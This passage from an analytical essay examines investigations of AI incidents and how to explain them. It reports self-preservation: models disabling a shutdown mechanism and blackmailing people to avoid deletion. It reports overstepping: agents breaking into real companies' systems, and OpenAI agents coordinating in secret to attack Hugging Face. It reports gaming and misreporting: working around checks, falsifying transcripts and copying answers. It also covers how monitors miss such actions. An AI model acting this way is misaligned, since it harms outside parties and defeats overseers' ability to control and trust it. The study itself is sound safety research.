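The user's intent can also be an unclear standard. In another case from the same study, DeepSeek V4 Pro used a colleague's account to open a request to change shared code, after writing that switching accounts might be risky. When the user expressed concern, the model decided to use the colleague's account again to withdraw the request, reasoning that the user wanted it gone. That served the user's latest wish by the means the user had questioned, and the colleague had no say. The definitions also don't cover a model that faithfully carries out a harmful request, which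 Anthropic (2026) treats separately as "harmful compliance".

### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which researchers investigated alarming behaviour and found a less sinister explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results when the real ones contained false and defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic found that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection, text planted to hijack a model, which it had been trained to ignore.

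In another case, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

In 86% of runs of a test by Hopman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction explains most of the blackmail, but the remaining 18% still needs an explanation.

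The evidence is weaker in a case involving Kimi K2 Thinking. Its task was to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general, but it often copied the answers to the sample problems into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it write down, after each turn, whether it was in danger of doing this. The post concludes that Kimi had shown poor judgement and wasn't deliberately gaming the score. But being asked may also have suggested to Kimi that somebody was checking, which could deter a deliberate cheat.

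These cases show that a bad action alone is poor evidence of a bad motive. They don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, because they were chosen to make this point. Not all of them are mistakes by the post's own definition. In one, Claude Mythos Preview's drive to finish the task outweighed the risks, and it used methods its users would not have approved of. If it knew they would object, this was misalignment rather than a mistake.

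### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

In one investigation the post describes, Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up a type checker to run before every commit (a saved change to the code). A type checker is a program that finds places where code confuses one kind of data with another. Kimi then had to commit a small file of its own, but the code already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

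The researchers first tested whether Kimi was avoiding effort. If it was, workarounds should have become steadily rarer as the researchers reduced the number of errors, and they did. If Kimi had sincerely thought that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did.

Both results are consistent with laziness, but neither rules out other explanations. Kimi might also use more workarounds on long lists of errors because it doubts that it can fix them all correctly. The third-person answers show that Kimi could recognise the right course, but not that it did so while working. In the secret-number task, Singh and colleagues found that the same model called opening the forbidden file legitimate 80% of the time when they asked in the first person, as part of the run, and never when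 they asked in the third person. Kimi may have defended an action it judged illegitimate, or being in the middle of the task may have changed its judgement.

Next, the researchers tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and predicted that a knowingly disobedient model would choose to show less more often after a workaround. Kimi never showed this preference. According to the post, the test could have missed a guilty motive because Kimi might have suspected a test, failed to understand the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

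A model might also disobey knowingly without hiding it, as people often do with minor rules. If a model that knowingly disobeys has only an even chance of hiding it, then finding no cover-up halves the odds that Kimi knew, which falls well short of showing that it didn't. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper that covers this case, treats Kimi's preference for less effort as real, but reports only an absence of evidence that Kimi believed it was going against the user's wishes.

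### Four intrusions and a withdrawn explanation

Anthropic had to explain far more serious behaviour. Four of its models gained access to outside systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve secret text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error in exercises built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

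| Model | What it did | How its chain of thought described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside system, then stopped | A replica, until the model recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | A real system that belonged to the exercise |
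| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Gained control of an outside system after failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what the models had written. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It investigated the first three incidents in depth but only briefly investigated the Opus 4.6 case, which it discovered later.

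### What the models wrote

Opus 4.7's chain of thought is evidence against the July account. The model wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target.

Mythos 5's chain of thought fits the July account much better. In its reasoning, the model treated 72% of the results it received as part of the simulation and didn't address whether another 27% were real or simulated. It clearly called a result a sign of the real internet in only three cases (1%). In one of these, it added that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

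Anthropic showed the same results, one at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which rated 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, so Anthropic concludes that the original context had biased it.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the instances that saw the results in isolation had not read the statement that there was no internet access. Suppose that statement made a simulation 99% likely, and that each sign of a real system is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, a simulation is still 96% likely. After four independent signs, the internet is probably real (72%). The signs in the incident weren't fully independent, since one very thorough simulation could produce them all. But Mythos 5 encountered a great many of them and never systematically tested its assumption,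 so the charge of bias seems fair.

A chain of thought can also mislead its reader. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, which uses another model to look for dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What the models answered when asked

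Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at chosen points and inserted a question. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% two hundred actions later and was near zero by the time the model published the package. It rose again to about 40% after the harness condensed the conversation for the second time. A settled belief should not change this much when the harness condenses the conversation.

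Anthropic infers from the early answers that Mythos 5 knowingly took actions that might do harm. This inference goes somewhat too far, because asking the model about real systems makes it consider them, and nobody asked it about them during the incident.

The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question promised that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses concerns when it communicates with people, but the model could also have inferred from the promise that there was something to confess. When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases. In 56%, it took back the admission and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated, so at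 least one of its two answers must have been wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of answers. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had none. It may never have thought about whether it was authorised, or it may change its answer when asked pointed questions.

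Other research shows that a model's descriptions of itself can be informative but aren't reliable. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* reports that as researchers trained models to behave badly and then well again, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness closely followed their behaviour, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. But training can break this connection. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. Even an accurate description of a general tendency wouldn't show that a model can correctly explain a particular action. In the funding-email study, the reasons Kimi gave most often weren't the ones with the largest effect.

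### Changing the evidence

Testing whether a reason contributed to the action, as Davidson requires, takes a different experiment. Anthropic used resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point in a transcript. Anthropic edited the evidence about the target and measured whether the model still acted against the target.

| Model | Edit | Runs that continued |
|---|---|---|
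| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the server is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record of a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
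| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Real company's name replaced by a fictional one | 100% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning starts with a statement that the target is real | 0% |

The results support a fairly ordinary explanation for Opus 4.7, that it attacked because it believed it had permission. Evidence that it lacked permission stopped most of the attacks, while evidence that the company was real made no difference. The belief was careless, since in the reruns the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

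Mythos 5 is harder to explain. When shown signs of a real internet, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it attacked just as often. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the July account. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it was confident that it was in a simulation, lowering that confidence should have reduced the attacks.

Yet an inserted statement that the server was neither emulated nor a replica did stop attempts to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So the model's belief about whether the server was real had some effect. A slim possibility that everything was simulated seems to have been enough for the model to carry on, which is close to the legal idea of recklessness. But servers don't normally come with a statement like the inserted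 one, so the model may have read it as a warning from the operators as well as a fact about the server.

Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 also continued partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if three of the model's own turns came in between. Singh and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek R1 deceived people partly to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. This tendency to continue is a simple factor that predicts behaviour, so it might count as a motive in the post's sense. It isn't a reason in Davidson's sense, because it involves no belief that the action would achieve anything.

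In the incident, the internal research model stopped after it recognised a real company. Concern for outsiders is a weak explanation, because the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. It never stopped when the company's name was fictional, so the real name made stopping possible, but whether it then stopped was largely luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 turns. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes earlier work that treats such randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

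Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is hard to reconcile with its own investigation. The July account was wrong because it relied on what the models wrote, and resampling provided the clearest evidence against it. The edited transcripts also have a weakness, because each one still contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more.

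### Looking for unstated doubts

Anthropic then searched the activations for signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements. The chain of thought explicitly mentioned a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), a natural-language autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. A second tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually precede a given word. It detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

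Anthropic calls this weak evidence, which seems right. Autoencoders can produce false details, and the 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for runs in which the environment really was simulated. Even a correct reading would show only that the information was present, not that the model believed it or was hiding it.

The autoencoder also described some of Mythos 5's follow-up answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that this description may only summarise the text, since the model would probably have continued its task and was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

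For the internal research model, the tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It found none in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. This comparison is weaker evidence if the second group is the 15 remaining answers to the same question, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a sample of 15 would contain no such signs about half the time.

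### Replication and the search for a cause in training

An incident is only one run, or a few, so Anthropic built a simulated version in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. With that many runs, a gap of about 50 points is too large to be chance, so Mythos 5 is more disposed than the newer models to act this way in the simulation.

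The replication can't show how any of the models would treat targets they believed were real. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that something about the situation was fake. The automated auditor that ran the simulation also tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised all the rates.

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of attempts early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. In the most common form, which made up about 42% of the flagged attempts, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. In about 0.025% of attempts, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true in training. Because the rates did not rise, Anthropic found no sign that training consistently rewarded the habit, and it identified no single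 root cause. It concedes that the mild forms may have little to do with the severe form.

Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without deliberately impossible tasks probably contributed. Those tasks rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with them and one without, and it released the one without partly because employees found it more usable. That version was also penalized in training for unnecessary clarifying questions, which might itself discourage a model from stopping to ask, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the missing tasks.

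A later experiment is better evidence. The released model and a version trained on more such tasks started from the same point midway through training, where the average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 out of 10. The score fell to 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the other version. The lack of these tasks can count as a cause in the way that a missing safeguard can. But the experiment showed only that adding them reduces biased reasoning, not what produced it.

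Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The resampling of Mythos 5 most needs repeating, with a more natural statement that the server is real, because it is the main evidence on whether the model was deceived or reckless.

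## Reconstructing the sequence of events

Anthropic knew which model had carried out each of its intrusions and could study the runs one at a time. Reconstructing events was harder for OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and investigators had to establish what the agents had done before anyone could explain why.

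Political scientists use a method called process tracing to build process explanations of events such as the outbreak of a war. Each link in the chain of events needs its own evidence, because good evidence for one link doesn't support the others. If a chain has ten links, each 95% certain independently of the others, the whole chain is about 60% certain.

### Four tests for evidence

Stephen Van Evera named four tests of hypotheses in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). They differ in how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if a rival were true. In the invented incident, suppose investigators think the agent logged in to the server, and the rival hypothesis is that an employee did.

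- A straw in the wind is slightly more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. The company's administrator doesn't remember logging in that afternoon, but people forget such things.
- A hoop test is one that a true hypothesis almost has to pass. The agent must have been running at 14:35, when the login happened. If it had already stopped, it didn't log in. If it was running, that shows little, because it runs all day.
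- A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were false. The agent's notes might quote a file that exists only on that server. The absence of such a note would mean little, because the agent had no need to write one.
- A doubly decisive test settles the question either way. The server records which machine each login came from, and nobody but the agent uses the agent's machine.

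*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts process-tracing tests by whether passing them is necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. Passing a hoop test is necessary, passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient, and passing a doubly decisive test is both. Real evidence is rarely that clear-cut, so Andrew Bennett and others restated the tests in terms of probability.

On this Bayesian reading, investigators multiply their prior odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the agent or an employee logged in, then learn that the login came within an hour of the agent finding the password. They judge that this timing had a probability of 0.9 if the agent logged in and 0.3 if an employee did. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1,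 and the probability that it was the agent rises from 50% to 75%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 90%. But if the second piece is an automatic alert that repeats the time from the same log, the probability stays at 75%.

The table uses made-up probabilities to show how the tests differ, again starting from even odds.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | If the rival is true | Hypothesis after finding the evidence | After not finding it |
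|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.01 | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

Investigators rarely have real figures for such a table, but the method is still useful because it makes them ask how likely their evidence would be if they were wrong. It can't help when the true explanation is missing from the list. For example, if an outside hacker had found the same password, evidence that cleared the employee would wrongly count against the agent.

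### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to discover unexpected behaviour by agents in one of its tests. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

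Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to its own intrusion. OpenAI writes that this match meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Its caution seems right, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the address of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker was unlikely to have left both, so this was nearly conclusive evidence that the incidents were the same.

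No one disputes that the intrusion happened. Between July 10 and July 13, the agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to gain control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data.

### From a theft of answers to 1,200 agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret text as proof. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the early explanation that OpenAI's agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions.

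In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a much more complicated account. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared internal store of software packages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

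Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached this account over three visits to OpenAI's offices, though they had planned only the first.

| Visit | New evidence | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, then about 200 more, and the complete message board late on the last day | The board had 1.2 million entries, not the 150,000 in the first copy, and METR could draw no confident conclusions |
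| August 5–6 | Decoded files from the board, and links between messages and the agents that wrote them | Most of the attackers were missing from the selected transcripts |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for any agent that had used the board | METR could identify the authors of nearly all messages, follow their joint projects and see that agents had falsified some records |

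A simple check made the change between the second and third visits necessary. METR drew 100 messages at random, and 15 concerned the attack. It could find the authors of only three of these in the selected transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and in its own larger sample, roughly 30% of the attack messages had authors in the transcripts. The old dataset of selected transcripts therefore failed a hoop test, because if it had covered most of the attack, it should have included the authors of most of these messages.

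METR repeated the check with the final set of about 1,300 transcripts and linked 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set. It concluded that these agents had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of that size would still have at most one unmatched message about 4% of the time.

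The fuller data also showed that METR had misread a label that kept appearing on the board. METR had thought it referred to a phase of some project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, which had assigned hundreds of pieces of work to others.

### What the agents were looking for

The agents worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of setting up the board on July 8, but they carried on and attacked Hugging Face about two days later. If the attack had been only a way to get the answers, they should have stopped once they could produce them.

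The agents' messages and chains of thought show that they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the secret text. Many believed their tasks were impossible, so they wanted to appear to have succeeded in the intended way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

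METR also had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier runs. It judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A stolen solution that used the intended flaw would also have satisfied the check the agents imagined.

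OpenAI, which published its report on the same day as METR, still stresses that the agents were looking for solutions. The simplest version of that explanation fails the hoop test because the agents already had the secret texts. But there is only moderately strong evidence that most of the agents cared more about the scorer than about solutions.

OpenAI has good evidence about why agents turned to the board. In its evaluations, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Either this estimate is too high or models had "solved" at least 70 of the impossible tasks by some other route, which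 OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted.

### Fixing the order of events

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times by finding moments when an agent had looked up the time and spacing the actions between those moments evenly. It checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The two reports agree to within minutes on the main steps. METR puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on July 10 and OpenAI puts it at 9:41, although METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI 14. METR says an agent first ran its own command on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on July 11, and OpenAI says 16:07. This agreement counts for a little less because METR took some technical details of the attack from timelines that OpenAI and Hugging Face supplied.

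OpenAI dates the first entry on the message board to 16:01 on July 8, while METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00. These dates could both be right, because METR also reports that the agent that started the board had made some test entries about seven hours before its first message, when it was only looking for leaked information. If the 16:01 entry was one of these tests, the server log correctly recorded that an agent had written something, but only the transcript could show that it was not yet a message to anyone.

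The order of events also gives evidence about what drew agents into the attack and what ended it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part climbed rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read private files and another posted it to the board. This timing fits the idea that the post drew other agents in. Activity then dropped sharply when a large fraction of the agents stopped at about 1:30 on July 12, so Hugging Face's lockout on July 13 can't explain most of the decline. METR suspects that an outside process shut those agents down, but doesn't know what it was.

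### Unreliable analysts and falsified records

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed about nine of its researchers. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. People read many of the messages, but they read only parts of the transcripts, usually ones the agents had picked out.

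The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent that had disguised a malicious change to a Hugging Face program as a routine test, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the action. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the analysis was above all "very credulous" (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

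GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. About 5% of the agents were copies of it, and the rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but can't rule them out. Having a second copy check the first offers only weak protection, because both are likely to make the same mistakes. METR's strongest findings, such as the number of messages and the agents' ability to produce the secret texts, depend on records that people can check directly. Its finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans depends much more on what the AI analysts noticed.

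The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them (about 7%), agents had falsified the record of some of their commands. The true number is probably higher, since the AI classifier missed some known cases. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about wanting to deceive the scorer.

METR argues that larger falsifications are unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because agents would probably have progressed gradually from crude tests to thorough deception, and it would have seen some cases in between. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since more skilful falsifications are harder to find. Records from separate sources are a better safeguard. The message board was separate from the transcripts, and Hugging Face had its own evidence of what happened on its servers, so an agent that altered its own transcript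 would still have left traces in those other records.

### What happened before July

The agreement between METR and OpenAI covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The list of events in OpenAI's own report begins earlier, on April 20, when agents first wrote a file to the software store. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to reply.

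By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board. On June 27, staff investigated an alert and connected it with ExploitGym agents that were using the board, but the employees on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood why the board mattered, and within two days the agents had built another.

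OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. The combination may have been rare, but agents had been building message boards for about two months, and did so again after OpenAI wiped the store. An account that started on July 7 could describe the attack correctly and still make it seem that the agents had come across the board by chance.

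OpenAI also reviewed chains of thought from earlier training. It found that, over the training runs that led to the incident, agents had increasingly cheated and probed surrounding systems for tools the task had not provided. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. In some cases training had rewarded the behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored and received a high score for copying it.

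If training taught the model these habits, they should have become more common as training went on. Most of them did, so the hypothesis passes a hoop test. But the rates could also have risen because the model got better at finding ways to cheat, without becoming more willing to cheat. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the faulty tasks and see whether the habits still appeared. Its report describes no such experiment, and METR's agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

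### What METR proposed

In July, shortly before its first visit, METR had set out what an investigation of this kind should cover. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that companies systematically record such incidents and commission deep investigations of the worst ones, led or at least reviewed by independent researchers.

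To establish the scope of the misbehaviour, METR asks which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how their reasoning changed. It also asks whether the models deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find the root cause, it asks what motives were behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

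The Hugging Face investigation answered most of the questions about scope, but not whether the agents would have done something worse or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It did not address the questions about training. The table shows what each kind of access can establish and which kinds METR had.

| Access | What it can establish | In this investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts and messages | Who did what, and in what order | About 1,300 transcripts and nearly the whole board |
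| Interviews with staff | How the company set up the test and selected the data | About nine researchers |
| Running the model | Whether changing one factor changes the behaviour | Not for the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Training data and scores | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Excluded |
| Ablations (retraining without one suspected ingredient) | Whether that ingredient produced the behaviour | Excluded |

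METR could not run the main model, which greatly limits what it could establish. Anthropic could change one fact in a transcript and see whether its model still attacked. METR could show that agents wrote about the scorer before they joined the attack, but not whether they would have stayed away if told that the scorer made no such check. The agents' belief about the scorer is well documented and probably influenced their decision to join, but nobody has tested this.

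### Whether the terms were too narrow

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers in for only a few days. The agreed period was in fact two and a half weeks, but the criticism fairly describes the evidence METR saw. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity from late May onwards. METR could not assess why OpenAI missed those chances, because its agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation had worked.

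METR had answered part of this criticism in its report. OpenAI first offered the researchers two days, then invited them back twice with more data each time, which METR says greatly improved the results. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR says that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim passages from the chains of thought, while METR's private report had contained over 100, so outsiders can check only a small part of the evidence.

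METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. This admission supports the critics' main point. An investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next investigation has a reason to be gentle in this one, even if nobody asks for it.

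The narrow terms weaken some conclusions more than others. METR showed that it had nearly all the relevant messages and authors for the days of the attack, so its account of those days is credible even though OpenAI chose the dates. The only public account of how the behaviour arose in training is OpenAI's summary of its own review, which nobody outside the company has checked.

### Searching for the first error

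Since people can't read millions of tokens for every incident, researchers are trying to automate the search for what went wrong. The simplest method compares a failed run with a successful one and marks the first step where they differ. But two runs of the same model usually differ within a few words, even when both succeed, so someone still has to judge which difference mattered.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if the agent had done it correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. When language models tried to identify the same agents and steps, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the exact step.

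*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having a model propose a correction for each suspected step and predict what would have followed. It found the right step in about 47% of failures in automatically generated systems and 29% in hand-built ones. The predictions are still guesses. Rerunning the agents from the corrected step would test them, which takes more computing power but doesn't depend on a model's prediction.

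Even a perfect tool of this kind might not explain the behavior under investigation. Suppose the agent in the invented incident misreads an error message at step 4 and uses the stolen password at step 12. If it had read the message correctly, it would have repaired the program and never looked for a password. Step 4 is therefore the decisive error, which explains why the repair failed. But many agents misread error messages without breaking into a server. To explain why this one acted outside its task, investigators have to examine step 12 and compare this agent with one that was just as stuck but asked for help.

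The definition also assumes that a correct run was possible. An agent given an ExploitGym task with no permitted solution therefore made no decisive error by this definition, although it could have reported that the task was impossible and stopped.

With many agents, the earliest error may not matter. In the Hugging Face case, the agents planned the attack on the main message board, which one agent had started by asking for help. If it had never asked, the others would probably have gathered on an older board, which had already been running for about five hours without that agent's knowledge, or built a new one, as they had in May. Removing the impossible tasks from the test would probably have prevented far more of this activity. No tool that searches the agents' transcripts for a wrong step could identify those tasks as the cause, because OpenAI had chosen them before any of the agents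 started.

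## Explaining by incentives, organisation and system design

An explanation based on the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test is structural. It shows why some agents were likely to seek help, but it can't show which one would start the message board or when.

### Foxes, flasks and family budgets

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel discusses a rabbit that a fox eats. The rabbit's encounter with that fox explains when and where it died. But the area was full of foxes, so another would probably have eaten the rabbit if it had taken a different path. The number of foxes therefore explains why the rabbit was unlikely to survive for long.

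The invented company whose agent found a password is in a similar position. Suppose its agents do 50 jobs a month, and each job has a 2% chance that the agent misuses a stray password. The chance of at least one incident in a month is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Deleting Tuesday's password would have prevented Tuesday's incident but left the next month's risk almost unchanged. Keeping all passwords out of the logs would bring that risk close to zero.

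In *Program Explanation* (1990), Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit show how a condition can be relevant to an event without producing it. In their example, a sealed flask of boiling water cracks when a fast molecule breaks a bond in the glass. The molecule produces the crack, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would strike hard enough. They compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although the electronics produce them.

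Sally Haslanger extends structural explanation to people's choices in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016). In her example, Lisa and Larry, an equally able couple, have a baby. They can't afford childcare, and women where they live earn less than men, so Lisa gives up her job. She chose this, but her preferences don't explain why she had these options, or why so many women in her position make the same choice.

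Critics object that structures cause nothing themselves. If the molecule broke the flask, the temperature seems to have contributed nothing further. Similarly, if particular engineers and agents did everything that happened in an incident, "the incentives" may be only a name for what they did. Jackson and Pettit concede that the temperature did not break the flask, but reply that it is still relevant because the flask would almost certainly have cracked even if that molecule had missed.

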